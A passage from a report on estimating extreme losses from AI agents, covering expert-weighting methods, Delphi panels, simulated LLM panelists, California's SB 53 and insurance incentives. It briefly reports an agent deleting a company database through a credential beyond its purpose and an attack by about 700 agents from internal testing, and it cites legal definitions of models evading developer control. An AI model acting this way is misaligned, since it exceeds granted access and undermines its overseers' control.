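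### Whether weighting improves the estimates

Most experts do poorly on their own. Hanea and Nane plot the scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006, and 73 percent had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. Only 6.7 percent of the combined estimates from 74 studies, some weighted equally and some by performance, were that low. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to come from pooling several people's distributions, with or without performance weights.

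Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in the 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when both methods were scored on the questions that had set the weights. In a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using four fifths of the questions and scored both methods on the rest. They did this for every possible split and averaged the results. With ten calibration questions, for example, there are 45 ways to choose the two for testing. Performance weights had the higher product of accuracy and information in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about one in a thousand.

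The weighted estimates scored better overall because they were narrower. Their information score was about twice that of the equally weighted estimates, but their statistical accuracy was about 75 percent as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, since accuracy often varies by a factor of 10,000 within a panel. That is reasonable for someone who needs a usable range for sea levels, but an insurer asking about extreme losses has more to fear from a range that is too narrow than too wide, and might prefer equal weights on the same evidence.

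Performance weighting also depends on having an accurate expert on the panel. Colson and Cooke found that its advantage was closely related to the accuracy of the panel's best expert, and not to the number of experts or questions. AI agents are new enough that a panel may not include anyone who can assess their harms accurately.

#### Clemen's objection

The fairer test, which uses questions that were not used to set the weights, exists largely because of Clemen (2008). In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, he removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he tried. If both were equally likely to win each study, performance weights would do at least that well 21 percent of the time.

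Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and gave a coin example. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80 percent and another at 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50 percent. If one tail is removed, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the second's weight. The forecast for heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent, which leaves 32 percent for the removed tail it has to predict. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the forecast always favors the wrong result. Over ten tosses, this makes the weighted forecast look about 100 times less likely to be right than it should.

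This is a good reply to the 9 out of 14. Holding back a fifth of the questions probably creates some of the same bias, which would make the 26 wins more impressive and might explain part of the lost accuracy. But the example also shows how sensitive the weights are. In a study of how radioactive material disperses in the atmosphere, which used 23 calibration questions, removing one question could leave one expert's weight anywhere from 41 to 100 percent.

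Clemen also asked whether the scoring gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question. Cooke's scores reward honesty only over a long series of questions. Cooke defends this by showing that scoring each question separately and adding up the results can rank a badly calibrated expert above a well-calibrated one. In his example, two forecasters predict rain on 1,000 days. The first is well calibrated, since it rains on 5 percent of the days given a 5 percent chance, on 15 percent of those given 15 percent, and so on. The second is badly calibrated, since it never rains when the forecast is below 50 percent and always rains when it is above. A standard question-by-question score still ranks the second forecaster higher, by 0.835 to 0.665.

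Although the example justifies scoring the questions as a set, the problem remains for an organization estimating its own losses. The method can identify people who estimate well, but it can't show that they have no stake in the answer. The target question usually goes unscored, so a manager could answer 15 calibration questions honestly, earn a high weight, and then understate the loss from the agent. Item weights would make this worse, because a low and very narrow answer to the target question would earn the manager extra weight on that question.

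#### Evidence since 2020

Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the studies. On the questions held back, average statistical accuracy was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether good scores are just luck. For each study, they randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the experts 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. Average accuracy in the real panel was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, while luck would produce two or three. Some experts are better than others, although they estimate that the differences could be chance in about a fifth of the studies.

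Cooke invented the method and co-wrote much of the research that supports it. The data are public, so other researchers can check the results, but their findings have been more mixed. Colson and Cooke describe two analyses by Lin and Cheng. One found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, and the other found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke add that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from the published ones, possibly because of errors in the code.

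Hemming and colleagues applied the method to predictions of events on the Great Barrier Reef, made by 58 people in eight groups. The groups had used the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate, discuss and estimate again. Performance weights sometimes helped, but the researchers concluded that nobody could guarantee an improvement in advance. They thought the method's main benefit was providing evidence that a chosen way of combining the answers, weighted or not, works on questions that someone can check.

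*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) found that a popular alternative score is more forgiving than the classical model because it is insensitive to location bias, the habit of guessing consistently too high or too low. This favors the classical model for worst cases, where the main worry is that experts consistently guess too low. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) applied five measures of accuracy to 6,864 estimates and found that the measures behave differently. One of them, the Anderson–Darling test, gives extra weight to the tails and may suit extreme losses better than Cooke's original measure.

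### What happens above the 95th percentile

In the classical model, the accuracy score depends on how often the true value exceeds an expert's 95th percentile, but not on by how much. If an expert's 95th percentile is $1 million, a true value of $1.1 million and one of $100 million have the same effect on the score. The score also treats errors in both directions alike. An expert with counts of 4, 2, 2 and 2 gets the same score, 0.001, as Expert B, whose counts are 2, 2, 2 and 4, but only B's upper limits are badly low.

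The method also requires an assumption about losses above the experts' highest 95th percentile, and the usual one is unsuitable for rare disasters. The analyst extends the range between the lowest and highest answers by 10 percent of its width at each end and assigns zero probability to any loss outside it. In the payroll example, the 95th percentile of the yearly loss is $500,000, and the loss with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exceeded is $40 million. If every expert gave the correct 95th percentile and the lowest answer was close to zero, the range would end at about $550,000. A logarithmic scale would not help much, since with a lowest answer of $10 the range would end at about $1.5 million.

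The analyst can fix this by asking for higher percentiles too. Hanea and Nane see no theoretical obstacle to using other percentiles, but the scores would be a poor measure of them. Cooke describes the information score as "tail insensitive". Suppose an expert whose 95th percentile is $500,000 raises their 99.9th percentile from $4 million to $40 million, and the background range runs from zero to $44 million. The information score would fall by only about 0.12, while half of the 322 experts in Hanea and Nane's data scored above 1.47. The method therefore barely penalizes an expert for taking extreme losses seriously, which is an advantage, but it doesn't reward the expert for being right about them either.

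Measuring an expert's statistical accuracy at extreme percentiles takes a great many questions. Suppose the true value exceeds an expert's 99.9th percentile 2 percent of the time, which is 20 times too often. On ten questions, there is an 82 percent chance that this never happens. The analyst would need about 150 questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Cruder overconfidence is much easier to catch. Someone as overconfident as Alpert and Raiffa's students would almost certainly miss at least once in ten questions. Calibration questions can therefore screen out people whose high and low estimates are far too close together, but a good score at the 95th percentile is weak evidence that someone can judge the 99.9th.

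Yearly losses are also difficult because the three percentiles have to be different numbers. Nothing of note happens at the payroll company in 70 percent of years, so the correct 5th and 50th percentiles are both zero. Hemming and colleagues replaced zeros with tiny numbers such as 0.0001. Asking separately about the frequency and size of losses avoids the problem.

### Calibration questions for AI agents

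Good calibration questions are hard to find in any field. For the 2018 ice-sheet panel, agreeing on the best set took longer than writing the questions. Hemming and colleagues advise that calibration questions draw on the same knowledge as the target questions, have the same format, and be neither easy to guess nor impossible to reason about. At least two people who know the field should review them. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions about the same subject as the target questions, with answers that arrive soon after the session. They also accept past results that the experts have not seen, or predictions about a neighboring subject, but treat past results from a neighboring subject as a last resort. They recommend at least 15 questions for a one-day workshop, whereas Cooke originally suggested eight to ten.

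Questions with known answers are harder to find for AI agents. Experts will have read about famous incidents, most companies have no severe losses of their own to ask about, and a change of model or permissions can make last year's logs irrelevant. But a company can create answers by running tests and drills. The payroll company could try questions about the results, though nobody appears to have validated questions of this kind.

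| Calibration question | When the answer arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the agent's actions will the access controls block in the next four weeks? | In four weeks | It concerns routine behavior |
| How large will the biggest error be in the next 1,000 payments that the agent prepares? | In about a month | Staff may not find every error |
| How many credentials in files that the agent can read would allow it to delete data? | After a scan and tests | An engineer may already know |
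| How many hours will it take to restore the payroll database from a backup? | At the next drill | A drill is calmer than a real failure |
| How many hours will pass before staff notice a false payment that an auditor has planted? | After the test | The staff in the test must not know about it |
| What was the largest payroll correction in the year before the company used the agent? | At once, from records | It concerns people's errors, and someone may remember it |
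| How many incidents involving agents will the AI Incident Database add next month? | In a month | It depends on what the editors hear about |

The question about the biggest error comes closest to testing judgment about extremes. If errors are independent, the median for the largest error in 1,000 payments is the size that about one payment in 1,400 exceeds. Experts therefore have to think about a rare event, whose size they learn within a month. However, everyday errors may have different causes from disasters. Someone who can predict the worst typing mistake in 1,000 payments may still be unable to predict what happens if the agent finds an administrator's password.

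The question about credentials is useful for that reason. Before the scan, the founder of PocketOS would probably have estimated zero, with a 95th percentile not much higher. Finding even one such token would have shown him that he was underestimating what the agent could reach, regardless of its effect on his score. No calibration question can test for pathways that nobody has thought of, but this one can reveal some of them.

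The full method may be too demanding for a small company. Free software does the calculations, but Cooke and colleagues warn that finding a qualified analyst is the hardest part. Whoever writes or reviews the questions can't be on the panel, which could rule out the two people who know the agent best. Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights may be better when performance weights fail on the held-back questions.

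A company with five or six suitable people could pool their distributions with equal weights and use the calibration questions as a simple check on upper limits. If the true value exceeds an expert's 95th percentile on three or more of 15 questions, the expert's upper limits are probably too low. That many misses would occur only about 4 percent of the time for an expert whose limits were right, but about 60 percent of the time for one whose limits were exceeded four times as often as they should be. The analyst could then show the expert the misses and ask for a new answer to the target question. The company should keep both answers on file.

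## Expert panels on AI risk

Recent panels on AI risk have given all experts equal weight, without the calibration questions that Cooke's method uses to score them. They rely on structured questions and discussion, usually in some form of the Delphi method, in which experts answer alone, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again.

### The IDEA protocol and its four questions

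The groups that predicted events on the Great Barrier Reef used a modified Delphi study called the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for AI. Each expert studies the background material and makes a first estimate alone, with written reasons. A facilitator then leads the experts in a discussion, mainly about where they disagree. They don't have to reach consensus. Each expert makes a second estimate alone, and the analysts combine these.

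For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and their best guess, then state how confident they are, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. In Cooke's method, by contrast, the analyst fixes the percentiles.

The analyst can convert every range to the same confidence level. Suppose a manager thinks a leak of payroll records would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, with a best guess of $630,000, and is 60 percent confident in that range. If the possible costs follow a lognormal distribution, the 90 percent range runs from about $67,000 to $6 million. If the manager had claimed 80 percent confidence in the same range, the upper limit would be only $2.8 million, so overstated confidence can halve the worst-case estimate.

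Murray and colleagues write that the four questions reduce overconfidence, but they cite a 2018 guide to the protocol and do not test the claim themselves. Their panel could not have tested it, since nobody knows the true values it was estimating. In the older experiments with students, neither rewording the extremes nor asking for them first made the ranges wide enough, which gives some reason for caution. If the format helps, it is probably because people can admit that they are only 60 percent sure of a range. An organization could reasonably use the four questions, but it should still check its experts' upper limits against known answers.

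### Dividing an attack into steps

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to criminals and spies who use AI in cyber attacks. It models nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a well-equipped state. In each, the expected yearly harm is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage if it does.

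To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They assumed that the attacker has to succeed at every step, so they multiplied the chances of success at each step, given success at the step before. In one ransomware model, the chance without AI is 50 percent for running code on the victim's systems, 70 percent for gaining greater control over them, and 90 percent for collecting the victim's files. The combined chance is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 31.5 percent. If AI raised the first two chances to 60 and 80 percent, the combined chance would rise to 43.2 percent, making the attack more than a third more likely to succeed.

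The researchers based the figures without AI on past attacks and had a specialist review each model. To test the review, they changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the researchers had warned him that some values might be false. His objections were also mild. The researchers had raised the chance of running code from 50 to 85 percent, and he called the new range "probably a little high" and suggested 60. The false figure may have partly anchored him, or he may have thought 50 was too low.

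### Fifty estimates from each expert

The researchers also wanted estimates for AI more capable than any that existed at the time. They used two benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI can do. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For each chosen task, they asked how likely attackers would be to succeed at this step if they used an AI model that could reliably solve that task but none harder.

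For the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert estimates ten quantities at each of five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 estimates. Each estimate consists of four numbers and a written reason, so an expert who completes both rounds gives 400 numbers. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only this model. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts, which were copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as different kinds of security specialist.

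In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later reran the ransomware study with their own simulated experts and published some of the human panel's median answers.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI that solves the hardest chosen task |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 |
| Ransom, if the victim pays | $550,000 | $750,000 |

The first two rows imply six times as many attempts, 12,000 a year instead of 2,000. With the larger ransom, the expected total paid would be about eight times as high, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. This estimate is rough because multiplying medians does not generally give the median of the product, and because the ransom figure comes from the first round.

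AI as capable as the best models of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. AI that could solve every benchmark task increased it further. Neither the number of attacks nor their quality explained most of the increase across all scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the harm. In their written reasons, the simulated experts mentioned AI tools getting in skilled attackers' way. But they also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the model without AI used, which lowers an average even if the best guess stays the same. For damage, the researchers fitted a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the lowest value is close to zero and the most likely is $1 million, reducing the highest from $20 million to $5 million cuts the average from $4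 million to $1.5 million. When an expected loss falls, an assessor should check whether anyone has learned something reassuring or the range has only become narrower.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Linking a hacking puzzle to the size of a ransom requires judgment, and the models leave out any improvement in defenses.

### What the median does to a worst case

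The cyber models are better suited to estimating average harm than extreme harm. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about an average, not how much worse a single attack could be. The fitted damage curve also ends at a maximum, so it assigns zero probability to any larger loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when the tail is fat, and they recommend modeling the tail separately.

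They also summarized the first round of estimates by the median, to limit the effect of outliers. This is sensible when an outlier is a mistake. One of the nine cybersecurity experts gave a figure three times lower than the one without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. In a worst-case estimate, however, the median can hide a lone dissenter's warning even more completely than an average does. Suppose eight people put the highest plausible loss from an agent at $1 million to $3 million, and an engineer says $40 million because she knows the agent can also delete the backups. The median would be about $2 million, and it would be the same if she had said $400 million.

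The cyber study's final calculation treats outliers better because it pools the experts' distributions with equal weights. But this preserves the engineer's warning only if she stands by it after the discussion.

An incident in Lorenz and Fritz's rerun shows how that could happen. The worksheet gave both an average ransom of $550,000 and the share of victims who pay, 30 percent. In each of two panels, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question was about the ransom when a victim pays. The fifth expert in each panel read the question correctly. After a summary described one expert as notably higher than the rest, one of the two who had read it correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, on the grounds that it was an outlier. The other kept its estimate and identified the misunderstanding. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded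 the question, all ten experts started within 6 percent of $550,000.

These were language models. People may be more stubborn, or less so if the outlier is junior to everyone else. A facilitator can reduce the risk by asking whoever gave the highest figure to explain it before anyone sees the group's median.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI, including fraud, job losses and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw how others had answered and why, and could change their ratings.

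For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A financial loss of $1 million to $100 million counted as substantial, $100 million to $10 billion as severe, and more than $100 billion as catastrophic. More than a million deaths and harms such as the worldwide collapse of democracy also counted as catastrophic. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and organizations take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

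The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm with no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

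With no new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm. Pragmatic measures reduced that number to five, but every risk still had at least a 5 percent chance.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, because they did not ask about the combined chance and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent, eighteen of them at 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. Dividing AI risk into 24 categories may also have raised the total, since splitting a risk into parts tends to raise people's estimates of the whole.

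The choice of experts could also have raised the figures. The researchers invited people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to suggest colleagues, advertised through professional networks and let people nominate themselves. Of the 826 people invited from the database or at a colleague's suggestion, 163 took part. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, but nobody tested their forecasting. They also decided which risks they were qualified to rate, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk, and then rate the dangers they work on, are probably more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with strong forecasting records.

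They describe their results as within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. That is close enough to show that the risks deserve attention, but an insurer would charge very different premiums for a 2 percent risk and a 20 percent risk. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, but it is still rough because the top three risks have almost the same average severity and their ranges of uncertainty overlap.

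### Language models as panelists

A full expert panel can take months. Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study with simulated panels in about 11 minutes, for $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. Each panel consisted of five copies of one language model in different roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. Another copy mediated and summarized their answers between rounds.

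Lorenz and Fritz first checked the panels on known quantities. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, the panels' average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates became little better than noise. This suggests that the panels used information about the particular systems, not just patterns in the numbers.

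The researchers also compared the panels with human experts in three earlier studies. One study asked about the chance that criminals would succeed in developing malware with AI. Two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 differed from the closer panel by 5 points.

The simulated panels did worst on the kinds of estimate needed for a worst case. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel had seen. On open-ended numbers, the two models' estimates could differ widely. With the most capable AI, the median estimate of the number of ransomware attackers was 27 from GPT-5.1, 175 from Opus 4.1 and 30 from the human experts. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea levels in 2050 under strong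 warming, both models' estimates were about half the human median.

Agreement within a simulated panel is also misleading. In the ransomware study, copies of the same model in different roles differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, but by only 0.5 after the mediator's summary. Different models in the same role started 4.8 points apart and were still 4.4 apart at the end. The five roles therefore provide much less variety than five people would. Anyone who uses such a panel should run at least two models and keep the first-round answers.

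In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' tails also grew fatter as the AI became more capable, while the simulated experts' showed no clear pattern. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a simulated panel is more likely to give a useful middle estimate than a useful worst case.

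### What a deploying organization can take from the panels

The harm scale from the Delphi study is a good prompt because it covers ten kinds of harm, including some that a company might forget if it thought only about money, such as damage to privacy, civil rights and the environment. But the levels are too broad for most companies. The payroll company's $4 million and $40 million losses would both count as "substantial". The company could keep the list of harms and set its own narrower levels.

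*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating likelihood and severity in bands that each span about a factor of ten when there is little data. This precision is realistic for a new agent, but an insurer would find it coarse. For example, a loss of $1 million to $10 million with a 0.1 to 1 percent chance per year has an expected annual cost of $1,000 to $100,000.

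The panels also give organizations an outside view of their risks. The Delphi experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, so bank staff who think their risks are unusually low should have good reasons. The experts also judged AI users and the public to be far more vulnerable than the companies that supply computing power and data, which is another reason to count harm to outsiders.

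None of these panels knew anything about a particular organization's systems. The 272 experts could not have told the founder of PocketOS, for example, that a token for changing web domains could also delete his database. The cyber models describe outsiders who attack with AI rather than an agent that misuses the access its owner gave it, and the Delphi study concerns the whole world.

A simulated panel can use a description of the organization's systems, but it will inherit any mistakes in it. If PocketOS had listed the token by its purpose, all five simulated experts would probably have given a mild worst case. With a tested list of what each credential can do, they might have suggested harm pathways the staff had missed. The company could also have rerun the panel easily whenever the agent's access changed. It should not ask the panel for numbers it can look up, such as how many payments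 the agent makes in a weekend.

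## California's reporting law and the insurance market

Expert panels and calibration questions help an organization that wants to know its worst case, but much less if it would rather report a mild one. Banks could hold less capital if they estimated smaller losses, and a company that reports a mild worst case for its AI agent may get cheaper insurance or fewer questions from a regulator. A law or an insurance contract can change what the company gains by being candid.

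### What California asks developers to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train the most computationally demanding AI models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their internal use of these models. The summary is due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule.

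A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
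- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from lawful federal activity or from information that is already public. It also excludes most ordinary accidents with agents. The payroll company's worst conceivable loss, $400 million, is less than half the financial threshold, and a mistake may not count, however much it costs, unless it fits one of the three descriptions.

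Under SB 53, each developer publishes its own framework for assessing and managing these risks and must then follow it. The law does not set a probability level or prescribe an estimation method, so one developer could assume that its monitoring works while another assumes that it fails. Cal OES would then have trouble comparing their summaries.

The word "any" is also a weakness, because a developer that assesses less has less to send. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that when an assessment triggers a reporting duty but has no minimum requirements, companies have a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring the published framework to cover internal use, but the developer writes the framework and can promise little in it.

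### Secrecy, penalties and whistleblowers

Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. From 2027, Cal OES will publish an annual report on serious incidents with the companies' names removed, but the law does not require a similar report on the summaries. The law also explicitly allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature and the federal government, but it has no such provision for the summaries. A developer can therefore be candid with little fear of publicity, but other developers may learn nothing from what it found.

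The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to send a summary or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Deliberately understating a risk is therefore illegal, but an overly optimistic estimate made in good faith would be hard to punish, especially when nobody has specified what a reasonable estimate looks like.

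Employees may be a better check. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who tell the authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

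The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who knows what an agent's credentials can do, but has no safety duties, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. At NASA, working engineers had the more realistic estimates of the shuttle's risk.

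### What the public knows about the filings

The public knows very little about what Cal OES has received. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for the summaries but does not give the number received. At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the office "can receive" them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), but that does not establish that any had arrived. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reported.

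Snow also said that the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report. Arnold and Llerena explain why it may not have qualified. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials often can't tell whether an incident meets those conditions until they have the details that a report would provide. New York and Illinois define reportable incidents the same way.

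The quarterly summaries could have filled this gap, because the attack came out of internal testing and OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI mentioned it to Cal OES.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. In November the state proposed setting its own baseline standards, requiring independent testing, and expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Common standards could make the summaries comparable, much as EPA's fixed assumptions do for chemical plants, but the proposals are not yet law.

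### Companies that only use agents

SB 53 does not apply to a company like PocketOS, which used an agent built on someone else's model. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, while organizations that use AI have lighter duties, which depend mainly on what they use it for.

EU law requires organizations that use AI for a "high-risk" purpose, such as screening job applicants, to monitor the system and report serious incidents. Some organizations, including public bodies and lenders that assess people's credit, must also describe the likely harms to people's fundamental rights before they start using the system. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to delay these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. An agent that only prepares payments would probably not be high-risk, and even organizations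 that must describe harms do not have to estimate an extreme loss.

A closer equivalent in finance is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to use data and scenario analysis to assess how severe disruptions to their technology would affect them. That assessment should cover an agent with access to a bank's payment system, although the act does not mention agents specifically. Most other companies have no comparable duty, so their insurers, clients and boards have to ask them for such an assessment.

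### Why insurers are excluding AI

Many older liability policies do not mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for an agent's mistakes without having charged for that risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They let an insurer remove some or all of this risk from a general liability policy. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion that removes coverage for any actual or alleged use of AI from some other policies, such as those that protect directors.

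Cyber insurers have moved partly in the other direction. Coalition, for instance, added wording in 2024 to confirm that its policies cover security failures caused by AI. But an agent that deletes a database with a valid credential may not have caused a security failure as the policy defines it. A company's liability policy could exclude AI while its cyber policy covers only attacks.

Insurers have few claims to learn from, and public records can be misleading, as the conflicting accounts of PocketOS's recovered data show. Insurers also worry that many customers could claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 0.5 percent chance per year of a $4 million loss from an agent. It should expect five claims a year, totaling $20 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 12 claims in a year is only about 0.2 percent. If all 1,000 agents use the same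 model and the losses come from a single fault in it, the average annual loss is still $20 million, but the insurer would owe $4 billion in one year out of 200.

No applicant can estimate this shared risk from its own records. The insurer can ask which model and hosting provider each customer uses, then estimate how much it would have to pay if one of those models or providers failed.

### When a low figure saves money

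Suppose the payroll company privately believes it has a 0.5 percent chance per year of losing at least $40 million. For simplicity, the company is responsible for its clients' losses as well as its own. An insurer offers to cover it for $400,000 a year if it states a worst case of $40 million, or $200,000 if it states $4 million. The table shows what the company gains and loses by giving the lower figure, using the chances and losses from the first payroll example.

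| Terms of the policy | Saved each year by stating $4 million | Average insurance payments lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays up to $40 million, whatever figure the company states | $200,000 | $0 |
| The insurer pays no more than the stated figure | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| The insurer pays up to $40 million but halves every claim if it finds a careless misstatement | $200,000 | $172,500 |
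| The insurer pays up to $40 million but refuses every claim if it finds a deliberate misstatement | $200,000 | $345,000 |

If the stated figure only sets the premium, a company gains by understating it. Using the figure as the coverage limit too removes most of that gain, because the company gives up $36 million of cover in the years when it would need it most. That cover is worth $180,000 a year on average (0.5 percent of $36 million). A company that could not survive a $36 million loss would probably choose the higher limit even though it costs slightly more on average.

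The insurance limit a company chooses is weaker evidence of the worst-case harm when other people bear that harm. If contracts cap the payroll company's liability at $5 million, it has little reason to buy $40 million of cover, and its choice of limit is no evidence of how much its clients could lose. A regulator or a large client could require a higher limit, but would first need its own estimate of the harm.

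The last two rows resemble English law. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose the important facts it knows or ought to know, including those a reasonable search would reveal. If it carelessly misstates one and the insurer would have charged twice as much had it known the truth, the insurer can pay half of each claim. If the misstatement was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium. The figures in the table assume that the insurer detects every misstatement. If it caught only half of the deliberate ones, the average payments lost would fall to $172,500 and lying would save money again.

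The act also requires statements of fact to be substantially correct, while statements of expectation or belief only have to be made in good faith. A worst-case estimate is mostly belief, so an insurer would struggle to reduce a claim on the grounds that a manager had sincerely guessed too low. The insurer would have a much stronger case if the company had written that its agent could not delete the backups, when a reasonable search would have found a credential that let it do so.

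Cyber insurers already rely heavily on factual questions. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said that it required a second form of identification for certain logins. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer required it only for its firewall, and the manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

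An underwriter assessing an AI agent could ask which credentials the agent can find, who tested what those credentials allow, and when staff last restored a backup that the agent can't reach. The underwriter should accept "we don't know" as an answer and charge a higher premium for it. Otherwise applicants will be tempted to write "no" without checking.

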